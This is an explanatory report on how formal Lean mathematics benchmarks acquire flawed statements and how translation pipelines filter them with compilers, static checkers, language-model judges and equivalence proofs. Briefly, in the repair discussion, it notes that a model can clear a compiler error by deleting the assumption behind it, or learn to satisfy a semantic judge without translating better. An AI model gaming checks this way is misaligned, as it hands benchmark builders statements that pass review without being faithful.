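# Filtering formal benchmark problems for validity, and what flawed problems do to measured scores

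## What a formal benchmark problem is and how it can be wrong

A formal mathematics benchmark is a set of mathematical claims that researchers use to test how well AI systems prove theorems. The claims are written in a formal language, which is precise enough for a computer to check a proof step by step. Most current benchmarks use Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, with Mathlib, its main library of definitions and theorems. miniF2F has 488 problems, many of them from school competitions. ProofNet has 371 undergraduate exercises, and FormalMATH has 5,560 problems at both levels.

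Nearly all of these problems began as ordinary mathematical prose. A person or a language model then translated each one into a *formal statement*, a claim written in Lean. Automatic translation is called *autoformalization*. A formal statement is *faithful* if it says the same as its source problem. The format is appealing because a computer grades the proofs, so nobody has to read them. But the computer checks a proof only against the formal statement, not the source problem. A benchmark problem counts here as *flawed* if it is ill-posed, unfaithful, unprovable, vacuous or wrongly keyed, and as *sound* otherwise. The examples below explain each term.

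### One problem from source to score

Problem 6 of the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) takes the side lengths a, b and c of a triangle and asks for a proof that

a²b(a − b) + b²c(b − c) + c²a(c − a) ≥ 0.

The problem also requires the solver to determine when equality occurs. The miniF2F version declares three real numbers, assumes that all are positive and that each is smaller than the sum of the other two, and gives the inequality as the goal, followed by `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. It omits the question about equality. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) prints this version beside a fuller one, which adds that the expression is zero exactly when a = b = c.

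A *prover* is an AI system that tries to prove a given formal statement. It receives this text and returns it with a proof in place of `sorry`. The proof usually consists of tactics, which are commands such as "simplify" or "solve by linear arithmetic", and each tactic builds part of a fully explicit proof in Lean's underlying logic. The *kernel*, a small program at the core of Lean, then checks the explicit proof. According to The Lean Language Reference, the official manual, bugs in tactics do not threaten Lean's soundness, because the kernel checks everything that tactics produce.

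The evaluation script that runs Lean adds some rules. *CombiBench* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 100 combinatorics problems, requires that the code compile, contain no `sorry`, introduce no new axioms and leave the given statement unchanged.

What remains is to turn verdicts into a score. Provers produce different output on each run, so researchers usually allow several attempts per problem and report *pass@k*:

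pass@k = (problems with at least one accepted proof in k attempts) / (all problems)

A problem counts as solved if any of the k attempts produces an accepted proof, so the choice of k can matter a good deal. When Liu and colleagues supplied the answers and asked only for proofs, Kimina-Prover Preview, a 72-billion-parameter prover, solved 2 of the 100 CombiBench problems with one attempt each, 6 with eight and 7 with sixteen.

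In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) gave provers 32 attempts per problem. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, an open prover, proved the triangle problem in its miniF2F form but failed after they restored the equality question. Each half of miniF2F has 244 problems, so proving the incomplete version adds about 0.4 percentage points to a score, the same as proving the complete problem would. Their rewrite also describes the triangle by its corner points and requires the prover to supply the condition for equality, so the failure doesn't cleanly measure how much easier the missing question had made the problem.

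### What the kernel guarantees

An accepted proof establishes only the formal statement as written, given the definitions and axioms that the statement and the proof rely on. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means, and the kernel checks only the first. The strictest procedure in the manual builds the proof in an isolated environment, replays it through the kernel and compares the proved statement with a trusted copy. The manual notes that human error in the trusted copy can still cause problems. Faults in the proof-checking software have occasionally let an invalid proof through, but fixing them does not correct a statement that was wrong from the start.

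A proof of the wrong statement counts as a success because the scoring script has only the formal statement, the proof and the kernel's verdict. The source problem, if the file includes it, is usually in a comment, which Lean ignores. If a formal statement is false, every attempt to prove it fails, and the result looks the same as when a problem is too hard for the prover.

### Ill-posed problems and wrong labels

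Some problems are wrong before anyone translates them into a formal language. Ammanamanchi and colleagues give the example of a problem about quadratic polynomials f(x) = ax² + bx + c, where a, b and c are positive integers. For two primes p < q, the polynomial must satisfy f(p) = f(q) = 17 and f(p + q) = 47. Subtracting f(p) from f(q) and dividing by q − p gives a(p + q) + b = 0, so b must be negative, and no such polynomial exists. The statement to prove in Lean is that a product over the solutions leaves remainder 71 when divided by 100. This is false, because a product over no solutions is 1 by convention.

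Other sources are ambiguous. One miniF2F problem gives √(x + √(x + √(x + …))) = 9 and asks for x. The dots stand for a limit that the problem never defines. Ospanov and colleagues tried two translation models, Herald and the Kimina autoformalizer, on this wording, and both failed. Kimina wrote out a very long chain of nested square roots. When the researchers replaced the dots with a sequence in which u(n + 1) = √(x + u(n)) and u(n) tends to 9, Kimina translated the problem correctly, but Herald still did not.

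Problems like these are *ill-posed*, meaning they have no correct answer, or have several depending on the reading. A *mislabelled* item has a sound source problem, but the benchmark records something false about it. On a benchmark that grades final answers, the label is the answer key. Most formal benchmarks have no separate key, since a proof is correct if the kernel accepts it, but their items still have an implicit label. By including an item, the builders assert that its Lean statement expresses the source problem and that the statement can be proved. The item is mislabelled if either assertion is false.

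The difference matters mostly for repair. An expert can fix a mislabelled item by correcting the Lean text, but an ill-posed source problem must be reworded or removed. Ambiguity is also harder to spot after translation. A formal statement has exactly one meaning, so the translator must pick one reading of the source, and the result looks as precise as any other item.

Some formal benchmarks have an ordinary answer key. In CombiBench, 45% of the problems require finding an answer before there is anything to prove. One such answer is the number of permutations of 1 to 8 that leave no even number in its own place, which is 24,024. For such problems, miniF2F includes the answer in the statement, so the prover only has to confirm it. Liu and colleagues object that finding the answer may be a large part of the difficulty. In their main setting, the prover fills in a blank and justifies its answer,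 and a script then compares the answer with the key. If the two differ in form, the prover may prove them equal in at most 42 characters. Without such a limit, a prover could answer "when does equality hold?" with "when the two sides are equal", which is true but uninformative, and do the substantive reasoning after seeing the key.

Suppose the answer key for the permutation problem wrongly listed 24,000 instead of 24,024. If the number is part of the statement, the statement is false and cannot be proved. If the prover must fill in the number, the problem is still impossible, because a proof of 24,024 fails the comparison with the key and no prover can prove 24,000. A benchmark that compares final answers without asking for proofs would also give credit to any system that made the same mistake as the key.

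### What translation drops and adds

Ammanamanchi and colleagues judge that most defects arise in translation. A common one is a missing assumption. In Problem 2 of the 1991 Asian Pacific Mathematics Olympiad, the midpoint of every pair of 997 points in a plane is coloured red, and the task is to prove that there are at least 1,991 red points. The first CombiBench version did not say that the points were distinct. If all 997 coincide, there is only one midpoint, so the statement is false. This report calls a statement that is false as written an *unprovable statement*. The same version also paired each point with itself, which coloured the original points red and would have made the problem easier if the points had been distinct.

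Leaving out the word "positive" can also make a statement *vacuous*, meaning that its assumptions contradict each other, so anything follows from them. In one FormalMATH problem, the assumption is that for every n, the sum of a_d over the divisors d of n is 2ⁿ, and the goal is to prove that n divides a_n. The source restricts n to positive integers, but the Lean version does not. In Mathlib, the set of divisors of 0 is empty, so at n = 0 the assumption becomes 0 = 1, which no sequence satisfies.

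Omissions from the goal are simpler to classify. One ProofNet exercise is to prove that every group with 312 elements has a normal Sylow p-subgroup (a subgroup whose size is the largest power of p that divides 312) for some prime p dividing 312. The Lean version omits both conditions on p, so a proof can use p = 1 and the subgroup that contains only the identity. This is a *weakened statement*, one that requires proving less than its source does.

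Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that omissions typically make a problem easier. That seems right for omissions from the goal, but not for omitted assumptions. A theorem with fewer assumptions covers more cases, so it becomes harder or false, as it did with the 997 points. The exception is an omission that lets in an impossible case, as with n = 0.

A translator can also drop a whole sub-question, as with the triangle problem. A less obvious case is a question from the 2000 American Mathematics Competitions, which asks for the maximum of AMC + AM + MC + AC over non-negative integers with A + M + C = 12. The miniF2F version states only that the expression never exceeds 112, and leaves out that A = M = C = 4 reaches 112. With a goal of this form, a wrong answer key can go unnoticed, because the statement would still be true with 120 in place of 112.

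Contradictory assumptions often come from mistranslating a convention that human readers understand. One source problem has positive numbers a₁ < a₂ < … < aₙ and sets aₙ₊₁ = a₁, so that the list wraps around. The translation required the entire list to increase, including aₙ₊₁, which is impossible because aₙ₊₁ equals a₁.

Some translations state a different problem from the original. Problem 6 of IMO 1981 defines a function by recursion and requires the value of f(4, 1981). The miniF2F version requires a proof that f(4, y + 1) = 2^(f(4, y) + 3) − 3, which is only a step towards finding that value.

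### How Lean's arithmetic changes a statement

In Lean, 2 − 3 = 0 if the numbers are natural numbers, because that type has no negative members and subtraction stops at zero. Lean's documentation page *Natural numbers* gives the example 5 − 10, which equals 0 in the natural numbers and −5 in the integers. Division of natural numbers rounds down, so 10 / 4 = 2. Division by zero gives 0 in both the natural and the real numbers, and the square root of a negative real number is 0.

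These conventions are deliberate. Every function in Lean must return a value for every input of its type, so the designers had to choose values for the undefined cases. In a thread in the Zulip Chat Archive (2023), which records the Lean community's forum, Johan Commelin defends well-chosen "junk values" because they save users from checking many side conditions, though he admits that they occasionally backfire. For example, the rule (a + b)/c = a/c + b/c holds for real numbers in Lean even when c is zero. However, Lean gives no warning when it applies these conventions. A beginner in the Zulip Chat Archive (2024) was surprised that Lean accepted a proof involving 4/3 in the natural numbers, and learned that 4/3 is 1 there.

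In one FormalMATH item, truncated subtraction reverses the claim to be proved. Let M be the set of numbers a² + 1 and N the set of numbers b² − 4b + 5, for positive whole a and b. Then M = {2, 5, 10, 17, …} and N = {1, 2, 5, 10, …}, and the problem is to prove that M is strictly inside N. The Lean version uses natural numbers throughout, so b² − 4b is 0 instead of negative when b is 1, 2 or 3, and the formula gives 5 each time. N becomes {5, 10, 17, …}, which is strictly inside M, so the formal statement is false.

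Rounding can also make a formal statement false. Another item asks for the smallest n with 1/2 < n/9, which is 5. Division in the natural numbers rounds down, so 1/2 is 0 and n/9 stays at 0 until n = 9. The formal statement that 5 is the smallest such n is therefore false. Mechanical checks can flag many such expressions before anyone attempts a proof.

A formal problem can also be wrong because a library function differs from its usual mathematical meaning. One miniF2F problem is to prove that r³ + 1/r³ = 5778, given that ∛r + 1/∛r = 3. Mathlib's power function follows a definition from complex analysis, so a negative r to the power 1/3 equals half the ordinary cube root of −r. If s is that root, the assumption becomes s/2 + 2/s = 3, which has the solutions s = 3 ± √5. Both give a negative r, so r³ + 1/r³ is negative and cannot equal 5778. Ospanov and colleagues proved in Lean that the original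 statement has a counterexample of this kind.

Faithful translations can reasonably differ in how they handle such cases. A 1990 competition problem asks for the positive solution of an equation with three fractions. miniF2F assumed that the three denominators were non-zero. Ospanov and colleagues removed these assumptions because the source does not state them and the theorem is true without them. But on paper the equation makes no sense if a denominator is zero, so contestants do not have to consider that case. In Lean a fraction with a zero denominator equals 0, so without the assumptions the prover has to rule out each zero denominator separately.

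### A minimal period of zero

The vacuous version of problem C6 from the 2011 IMO Shortlist, the pool from which the competition's problems come, combines several of these difficulties. The problem concerns an infinite periodic word W in the letters a and b, with minimal period N > 2ⁿ, where n is a positive integer. A finite, non-empty word U is "ubiquitous" if Ua, Ub, aU and bU all appear in W. The task is to prove that at least n words are ubiquitous.

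"Minimal period N" needs two assumptions in Lean: N is a period of W, and no smaller number is. An earlier version of CombiBench wrote the second one as

∀ N′ < N, W does not have period N′,

with N′ ranging over the natural numbers. In Lean these include 0. A word has period c if W(z + c) = W(z) at every position z. For c = 0 this says W(z) = W(z), which is true of any word at all.

The assumptions contradict each other. Since n is at least 1, N is greater than 2, and so 0 < N. The minimality assumption therefore applies to N′ = 0 and implies that W does not have period 0. But W does have period 0. Ammanamanchi and colleagues print a model's proof that derives this contradiction in about ten lines and concludes the theorem from it, without ever using the ubiquitous words. The kernel is right to accept the proof, because the conclusion does follow from the assumptions. Testing whether assumptions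 conflict is an ordinary proof technique, so a prover can find such a proof without looking for loopholes.

Writing 0 < N′ < N fixes the error, and the current version of CombiBench no longer has it. Five doctoral students and a master's student, including a major Mathlib contributor and a Mathlib reviewer, wrote the CombiBench statements by hand, and almost every IMO-level problem took them more than three hours. The error is still easy to miss, because a mathematician reads "smaller period" as "smaller positive period" without noticing, and the faulty statement compiles.

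The table sorts the flaws by what they do to an item. "Easier" includes items that have become trivial.

| Flaw | Example | Effect on the item |
|---|---|---|
| False source problem | Quadratic polynomials that cannot exist | Impossible, if the translation keeps the error |
| Ambiguous source problem | Nested square roots ending in dots | Merely different, depending on the translator's reading |
| Missing assumption | 997 points that may coincide; divisor sums at n = 0 | Usually harder or impossible; easier if the omission creates a contradiction |
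| Missing condition in the goal | Sylow subgroup with p = 1 | Easier |
| Dropped sub-question | Equality case of IMO 1983 Problem 6 | Easier |
| Extra assumption | Non-zero denominators | Easier, though arguably faithful in this case |
| Different goal | Recurrence in place of f(4, 1981) | Merely different |
| Wrong number type or library function | M and N in the natural numbers; cube root of a negative number | Impossible in the examples here; other cases can be easier or merely different |
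| Contradictory assumptions | Increasing list that returns to its start; IMO Shortlist 2011 C6 | Easier: any conclusion follows |
| Wrong answer key | 24,000 in place of 24,024 permutations | Impossible, unless the goal is only a bound that the wrong number also satisfies |

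## Translating the source problems and running the mechanical checks

Writing formal statements by hand is slow, so anyone who wants thousands of them has to let language models write the first drafts. Many drafts are wrong, and builders remove the wrong ones in stages, usually starting with the checks that take the least effort. Mechanical checks come early because a computer can run them without interpreting the source problem.

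### Producing candidates

Yu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *FormalMATH*, ran several translation models on each problem and took several candidate statements from each model. They trained these models themselves because they found few mature open ones. To build the training data, they had a general-purpose model such as GPT-4 translate problems into Lean and kept the 9,260 pairs of problem and statement in which the statement compiled. They used no other filter, so the training data presumably includes mistranslations that compile.

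Taking many samples raises the chance that at least one is right. If each sample had an independent 20% chance of being right, the chance of getting at least one right answer in ten samples would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. But real samples are not independent. If a model hasn't learned how Mathlib defines a concept, it will get that concept wrong in nearly every sample, so taking more samples adds little.

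*MathForm* (Pu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore searches the library before translating. A language model reads the problem, decides whether it needs information from Mathlib, and sends a few queries to a search tool. The tool returns the top two results for each query, which can be definitions, theorems or existing formal statements. The same model then writes the Lean statement with these results in its prompt.

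Search can't help if Mathlib lacks the concept. For *MathAdv*, Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues (2026) collected 321 advanced problems and left 23 without a Lean version because of such gaps. Some problems in Riemannian geometry, for instance, need definitions that Mathlib doesn't yet have. A formal benchmark is therefore skewed towards the areas that Mathlib covers well, even before any filtering.

### Discarding a failed candidate or repairing it

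Yu and colleagues discard a candidate that does not compile, whereas Pu and colleagues send it back for revision. Their pipeline first rejects any output that contains proof steps or other material beyond the statement, and then compiles the rest. A language model then judges whether each compiled statement is faithful to its source (a *semantic check*). After a failure, the generator receives the compiler's error message or the judge's objection and tries again, for at most three rounds. Pu and colleagues discarded problems that failed all three. Of the pairs they kept, about 69% passed in the first round, 20% in the second and 11% in the third.

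Pu and colleagues argue that filtering can only select from what a model produces in a single pass, and that a rejection alone doesn't show where the mistake is. The 31% from later rounds seems to support them, though that figure compares three rounds with one attempt, and new samples might have succeeded on some of the same problems.

*FormalEvolve* (Lu, Wang and Liu, 2026) made a fairer comparison by giving each method 100 model calls per problem. It counted a problem as a success if at least one statement compiled and passed a semantic check. On 186 ProofNet problems, the Kimina autoformalizer succeeded on about 71% with fresh samples alone. Using some of the calls to fix compiler errors made almost no difference, but also revising statements that had failed the semantic check raised the figure to 78%. Fresh sampling had already produced a compiling statement for 90% of the problems, so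 compiler errors were no longer the main obstacle.

For Qwen3-30B, a general-purpose model, compiler-guided repair on CombiBench raised the share of problems with a compiling statement from 30% to 90%, but the share with an accepted statement rose only from 20% to 26%. Adding semantic repair raised the accepted share to 39%. A compiler error contains no information about the source problem, and a model can clear the error by deleting the assumption that caused it.

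In semantic repair, the same judge supplies the objections and decides what counts as a success, so a model could learn to satisfy the judge without translating any better. A manual audit by Lu and colleagues is somewhat reassuring. On 50 ProofNet problems, reviewers rated 42 accepted statements as faithful for the full system, which combines repair with a search over earlier candidates, compared with 43 for plain sampling.

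Repair loops also take time, since running Lean is slow. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Autoformalizer with Tool Feedback*, report that about 40% of the Kimina autoformalizer's statements fail to compile. They reject statements with obvious errors, such as missing imports and unmatched parentheses, before starting Lean. They then compile statements with the same imports together in one file and use line numbers to match each error to its statement. The semantic check takes longer still, so they run it only on statements that compile. Their model sometimes repeated the same syntax error several times in a row, so they trained it further on pairs of attempts at the same problem, favouring the attempt that needed at least three fewer revisions.

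### What compiling a statement tests

When Lean compiles a statement that ends in `sorry`, it parses the text, looks up the names and checks that each expression has the right type for its place. If the source statement is "x divides y", writing the goal as x / y causes an error, because x / y is a number and a goal must be a claim, but writing that y divides x compiles even though it reverses the claim. Compiling does not test whether a statement is true, whether its assumptions are consistent or whether it matches the source. Whether a statement compiles also depends on the version of Lean and Mathlib, because names and definitions change.

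Language models are a poor substitute for running the compiler. Yuan and colleagues tested four models on "junk theorems", short pieces of Lean code that look like nonsense but compile, for example because Lean returns 0 as the first element of an empty list of numbers. GPT-5.5 correctly predicted that the code would compile in 58% of cases, GPT-4o in 18%, and two DeepSeek models in 4%. Every item compiles, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%, and the test can't show how often models approve broken code. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 1.91 out of 2 for explaining what the code meant but wrongly predicted failure 96% of the time, so a model can evidently understand a statement without correctly predicting whether Lean will accept it.

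### Undeclared variables

Lean can compile a statement that contains a misspelled name. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Headers and Signatures*, Lean by default turns an undeclared name in a statement into an extra variable when it can infer the name's type. In one of the manual's examples, a programmer misspells the type `Answer` as `Asnwer`, and Lean treats `Asnwer` as a new variable. An error appears only in the function body, which uses the values of `Answer`. A benchmark statement has `sorry` in place of a body, so the mistake may go undetected.

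Putting two assumptions in the wrong order can have a similar effect. In the Lean community forum post *Why does lean allow undeclared variables in hypotheses?*, Paz (2023) describes assuming that s is non-empty before declaring s as a set of real numbers. Lean created two different variables named s, and Paz found the mistake only after a proof step failed.

Suppose a benchmark item with this slip asked for a proof that if x is less than the supremum of s, then some element of s is greater than x. The non-emptiness assumption would apply to the wrong s, so the s in the goal could be empty. Mathlib defines the supremum of the empty set of real numbers as 0, which would make the empty set with x = −1 a counterexample. The statement would compile but be unprovable.

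The line `set_option autoImplicit false` turns the feature off, and Lean then reports an unknown identifier in both cases. A weaker setting, `relaxedAutoImplicit false`, still permits undeclared names made of one character, optionally followed by digits, so it catches `Asnwer` but not `s`. According to the Lean Language Reference, the feature is on by default in plain Lean projects but not in Mathlib. The reference also describes an editor display, new in Lean 4.18, that shows the inserted variables, but only to someone who opens the file. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend turning the feature off for all benchmark statements.

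### How the static checkers work

Lean's arithmetic conventions can change a statement's meaning even when every name in it is properly declared. Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote static checkers, programs that inspect a statement for known hazards. Many hazards have a *guard*, a condition under which Lean's result agrees with ordinary mathematics.

| Risky expression | Guard |
|---|---|
| a − b in the natural numbers | b ≤ a |
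| a / b, or the remainder of a divided by b | b ≠ 0 |
| Square root of x | x ≥ 0 |
| Logarithm of x | x > 0 |
| Conversion of an integer x to a natural number | x ≥ 0 |

For these hazards, the checker works in four steps:

1. It has Lean process the statement and determine the type of each expression. A minus sign looks the same for natural numbers and integers, so searching the text would not be enough.
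2. It goes through the expressions and looks for risky patterns.
3. For each match, it tries to prove the guard from the statement's assumptions. It uses three standard tactics, which look for the guard among the assumptions, simplify it, or apply linear arithmetic.
4. It reports the expression only if all three tactics fail.

If a statement contains n − 1 and assumes 0 < n, linear arithmetic proves the guard 1 ≤ n and the checker reports nothing. Ammanamanchi and colleagues estimate that the tactics prove about 60% of the guards that hold. The remaining guards, roughly 40%, produce false warnings. For example, p − 1 is harmless when p is prime, but a linear arithmetic tactic does not use the fact that primes are at least 2. The definition of a type, such as a type of positive real numbers, can also hide a guard.

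Other checkers look for outright faults. One tests small values for a counterexample, another tries to derive a contradiction from the assumptions, and a third searches the file for axioms, which are claims assumed without proof. Each finding comes with a certificate that a computer can check.

### One subtraction, flagged and fixed

Ammanamanchi and colleagues present a problem where P = t² − 12t + 180, t is a day from 1 to 6, and the task is to find the day when P = 160. The Lean version declares t as a natural number and states that P = 160 if and only if t = 2.

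Lean parses the formula as (t² − 12t) + 180, so the pattern for natural-number subtraction matches t² − 12t. The guard is 12t ≤ t², which for positive t means t ≥ 12. The statement assumes t ≤ 6, so the guard is false on all six permitted days. No tactic can prove it, and the checker reports the subtraction. The warning is correct because the subtraction gives 0 on each of those days, so P is always 180 and the statement fails at t = 2.

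The simplest repair is to declare t as an integer. Then P − 160 = (t − 2)(t − 10), and t = 2 is the only solution between 1 and 6. The checker no longer finds a match, because integer subtraction works normally. Another repair keeps the natural numbers but rewrites the formula as t² + 180 − 12t. The new guard is 12t ≤ t² + 180, which holds because 12t is at most 72. The first repair seems better for a benchmark because it keeps the source's formula.

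### What the checkers found

Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran the checkers on 13 variants of five benchmarks. These include ProverBench, which has 325 problems from competitions and textbooks, and ProofNet#, a version of ProofNet with human corrections. The checkers produced 4,833 findings, of which 398 have a certificate.

| Dataset variant | Problems | Findings | With certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
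| FormalMATH, full | 5,560 | 3,250 | 141 |
| ProverBench | 325 | 370 | 208 |
| ProofNet, original | 371 | 82 | 5 |
| ProofNet# | 371 | 67 | 1 |
| miniF2F, Yang's Lean 4 port, early | 488 | 79 | 13 |
| miniF2F, Yang's Lean 4 port, later | 488 | 135 | 6 |
| CombiBench | 100 | 78 | 1 |
| Six other variants | 2,615 | 772 | 23 |
| All 13 variants | 10,318 | 4,833 | 398 |

Possible division by zero accounts for 1,518 findings and natural-number subtraction for 796. Half of the 398 certificates, 199, concern axioms in ProverBench. These differ from counterexamples because an axiom can be true. For example, Ammanamanchi and colleagues print the axiom that −1 < −a/(1 + a) whenever a > −1, which is true because the right-hand side equals 1/(1 + a) − 1. The danger is that a prover could cite the axiom instead of proving the claim. The other 199 certificates include 79 counterexamples.

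Dividing 4,833 by 10,318 does not give an error rate. Seven of the 13 variants are versions of miniF2F, and two of those contain the same statements under different splits. The full FormalMATH set also overlaps with a smaller subset that the audit counts separately. One problem can produce several findings, which is why ProverBench has more findings than problems. Many findings are false warnings, and the checkers miss most faults, such as a dropped sub-question, that don't match a known pattern.

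The total number of findings can be misleading. The later version of Yang's port includes corrections to the statements, and it has fewer certified faults than the earlier one (6, down from 13), but total findings rose from 79 to 135.

### Filtering the warnings with a language model

To reduce false warnings, Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave a language model each warning with the surrounding theorem. They explained the hazard, listed useful facts such as "a prime is at least 2", and asked whether the guard followed from the assumptions. On ProverBench, filtering with GPT-5.2 cut the warnings by 35%, from 427 to 277. Warnings fell from 89 to 52 for subtraction, from 187 to 142 for division, and from 151 to 83 for functions such as logarithms. The exact size of the reduction is uncertain because the starting figures don't match the main audit, which lists only 370 findings of all kinds for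 ProverBench and 7 for subtraction.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that the filter kept every confirmed fault, but this is hard to reconcile with their own test on 55 hand-labelled ProverBench warnings, of which 42 were real. GPT-5.2 dismissed 7 of the 42 real warnings and kept 3 of the 13 false ones. Its accuracy was 82%, compared with 76% for treating every warning as real. The filter saves reviewers time, but a benchmark builder who discards everything it rejects could lose about one in six real warnings.

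## Checking that the formal statement says what the problem says

A statement can compile, raise no warning from a static checker and still express a different theorem from its source. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) gave 227 statements from university textbooks to a GPT-5.2 agent that could look up Mathlib definitions and compile its drafts. The agent produced Lean that compiled for 87% of the 227 statements, but Lean that also passed a semantic check for only 58% of them. Human reviewers examined all 67 statements that compiled but failed the check, and judged 54 unfaithful.

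No mechanical procedure can check in general whether a Lean statement matches a problem written in ordinary language, so most benchmark builders use language models as judges. A few methods replace part of that judgement with a proof, which is more reliable but covers fewer cases.

### Asking a model for a verdict

The most direct method is to show a model both texts and ask whether they mean the same thing. Zhang and colleagues did this in three steps:

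1. The judge receives the source statement and the Lean statement.
2. It grades faithfulness from 0 to 10. Under the written rubric, 9 and 10 mean that any discrepancy is negligible.
3. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro grade separately, and the statement passes only if both give at least 9.

In one source problem, a non-empty set of real n × n matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The Lean version looks the same but is false, because Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets both conditions. GPT-5.2 graded the Lean version 6 and Gemini graded it 10, so the pair rejected it. The human reviewers also disagreed, with grades of 10, 5 and 2.

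Ammanamanchi and colleagues had the model check for one type of error at a time. They wrote six prompts, each with a definition of the error and three worked examples, and told the model to answer "yes" only if it found a clear, concrete error of that type. This requires six verdicts per problem, but a reviewer of a flagged problem knows which type of error to look for.

### Translating the Lean back into ordinary language

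For FormalMATH, Yu and colleagues checked Lean statements with several general-purpose models, including o1-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each model translated the statement back into ordinary language, compared the result with the original problem, and judged the two "aligned" or "misaligned". A statement passed only if every model answered "aligned". Yu and colleagues reasoned that models translate out of Lean much more easily than into it and are good at comparing two texts in ordinary language.

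If the model can see the original problem while it translates the Lean statement back, it may restate the problem instead of translating the Lean. *TCSAlgBench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by withholding the problem during back-translation. The benchmark has 398 theorems from research papers in theoretical computer science, with Lean versions provided as a supplement. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 each ran two separate checks on a candidate Lean statement. The consistency check compared the back-translation with the theorem, and the degeneracy check looked for vacuous or trivial encodings. A candidate had to pass both checks from both models, and 221 of the 398 theorems ended up with a Lean statement that did.

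Back-translation can miss errors that come from Lean's definitions, even when the translator cannot see the original problem. A natural back-translation of the matrix statement would be "every non-empty set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity". This matches the source almost word for word, but it leaves out what Lean means by "inverse", which is where the two statements differ. A fluent translation can also leave out that subtraction stops at zero, or that a minimal period may be zero. A degeneracy check gives the judges a second chance to notice the zero period, because it makes the statement vacuous. The check is not aimed at the matrix statement, which is false but not trivial.

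### Training a critic

Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *CriticLean*, trained models to judge translations of problems into Lean. They began with 4,000 pairs of problem and Lean statement, half of them correct, with comments from human experts. Gemini 2.5 Pro expanded the comments into step-by-step explanations. To get more wrong examples, they had Gemini insert errors from an expert checklist into correct FormalMATH statements. They trained some models to imitate the explanations and others by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 if the verdict matched the expert label and had the right format, and 0 otherwise.

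The CriticLeanBench test set has 500 problems paired with formal statements, 250 correct and 250 wrong. Fifty of the wrong statements do not compile, which makes the test somewhat easier than the real task.

| Judge | Correct pairs accepted | Wrong pairs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.6% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-32B, before critic training | 96.0% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, after reinforcement learning | 88.4% | 14.4% |
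| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.2% | 48.8% |
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 60.0% |

Training mainly made Qwen3-32B stricter. The model accepted fewer wrong pairs but rejected almost three times as many correct ones, and its overall accuracy rose only from 85.6% to 87.0%. A benchmark builder with plenty of candidates may still prefer the stricter model. The older general-purpose models in the table accepted about half of the wrong pairs or more, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was one of the judges for FormalMATH.

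Peng and colleagues also had the Kimina autoformalizer retry each translation until the statement compiled and a critic accepted it. On 50 problems, human reviewers rated 38% of statements correct after a single attempt, 54% with retries only for compiler errors, and 84% with the critic added. But in a sample of 500 problems, the critic had accepted a statement for only 53% after up to 200 attempts.

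### Proving equivalence to a reference

If a trusted Lean version of the problem already exists, a computer can compare a candidate with it by proof. This approach is known as BEq, and its original version used a language model to write the proofs. Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking*, replaced the model with fixed sequences of Lean tactics. Their version, BEq+, tries to derive statement B from statement A as follows:

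1. A search tactic looks for a short proof of B that uses A. It may not use other theorems from the library.
2. If that fails, Lean matches the conclusion of A to the conclusion of B, and a few standard tactics try to prove A's assumptions from B's.
3. If that fails too, the tactics try to establish A's conclusion as an intermediate fact and finish the proof of B from there.

The procedure then runs in the other direction, from B to A. BEq+ counts the statements as equivalent only if both directions succeed.

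Suppose the reference makes a claim about every natural number n > 0. A candidate that assumes n ≥ 1 instead passes in both directions, because the two assumptions are equivalent. A weaker candidate that assumes n ≥ 5 follows from the reference, but these steps do not derive the reference from it, so it fails the check.

The ban on other theorems in step 1 matters because any two true theorems are logically equivalent. Each can be proved without the other, so a prover strong enough to prove B from scratch could "derive" it from any statement. A stronger prover therefore doesn't automatically make this a better test of meaning.

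Poiroux and colleagues tested the method on 3,752 hand-labelled translations of ProofNet problems. Of the translations that BEq+ accepted as equivalent to the reference, 98% were faithful, but it accepted only 48% of all the faithful translations. A simpler version that used only step 1 accepted 31% of the faithful translations and no unfaithful ones. Acceptance is therefore strong evidence that a translation is faithful, but a translation that is not accepted may well be faithful too.

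The method needs a correct reference, and someone building a new benchmark who had one would put it in the benchmark. References can also be wrong. Poiroux and colleagues found mistakes in 118 of the 371 entries in the published Lean 4 versions of ProofNet. The method is more useful for comparing translators, or for comparing candidates with each other. Zhang and colleagues compared 40 statements that an expert had confirmed with accepted translations of the same problems from other versions of their agent. Their adapted BEq proved 113 of the 183 pairs equivalent, including 67 in which the two statements were written differently. Such agreement is reassuring, but it can't expose a misreading that all the candidates share.

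### Checks that use a prover instead of a reference

A prover can expose some unfaithful statements. In *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) take problems with exactly one answer, replace the answer in the Lean statement with a blank, and have a prover try several values. If Lean accepts proofs for two different values, the statement must be unfaithful. In one source problem, the task is to find how many children can share 12 candies if each gets 4. The translation omitted the 4 and required only that the answer divide 12, so Lean accepted both 3 and 6.

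The check flagged 5.4% of the statements that three open translation models wrote for competition problems. It needs no judge, and a flag is nearly conclusive evidence that a statement is flawed. But it can flag a statement only if the prover finds two proofs, and the prover found none for 54% of the statements. It also misses statements that single out one wrong answer and statements that give the right answer to a different question.

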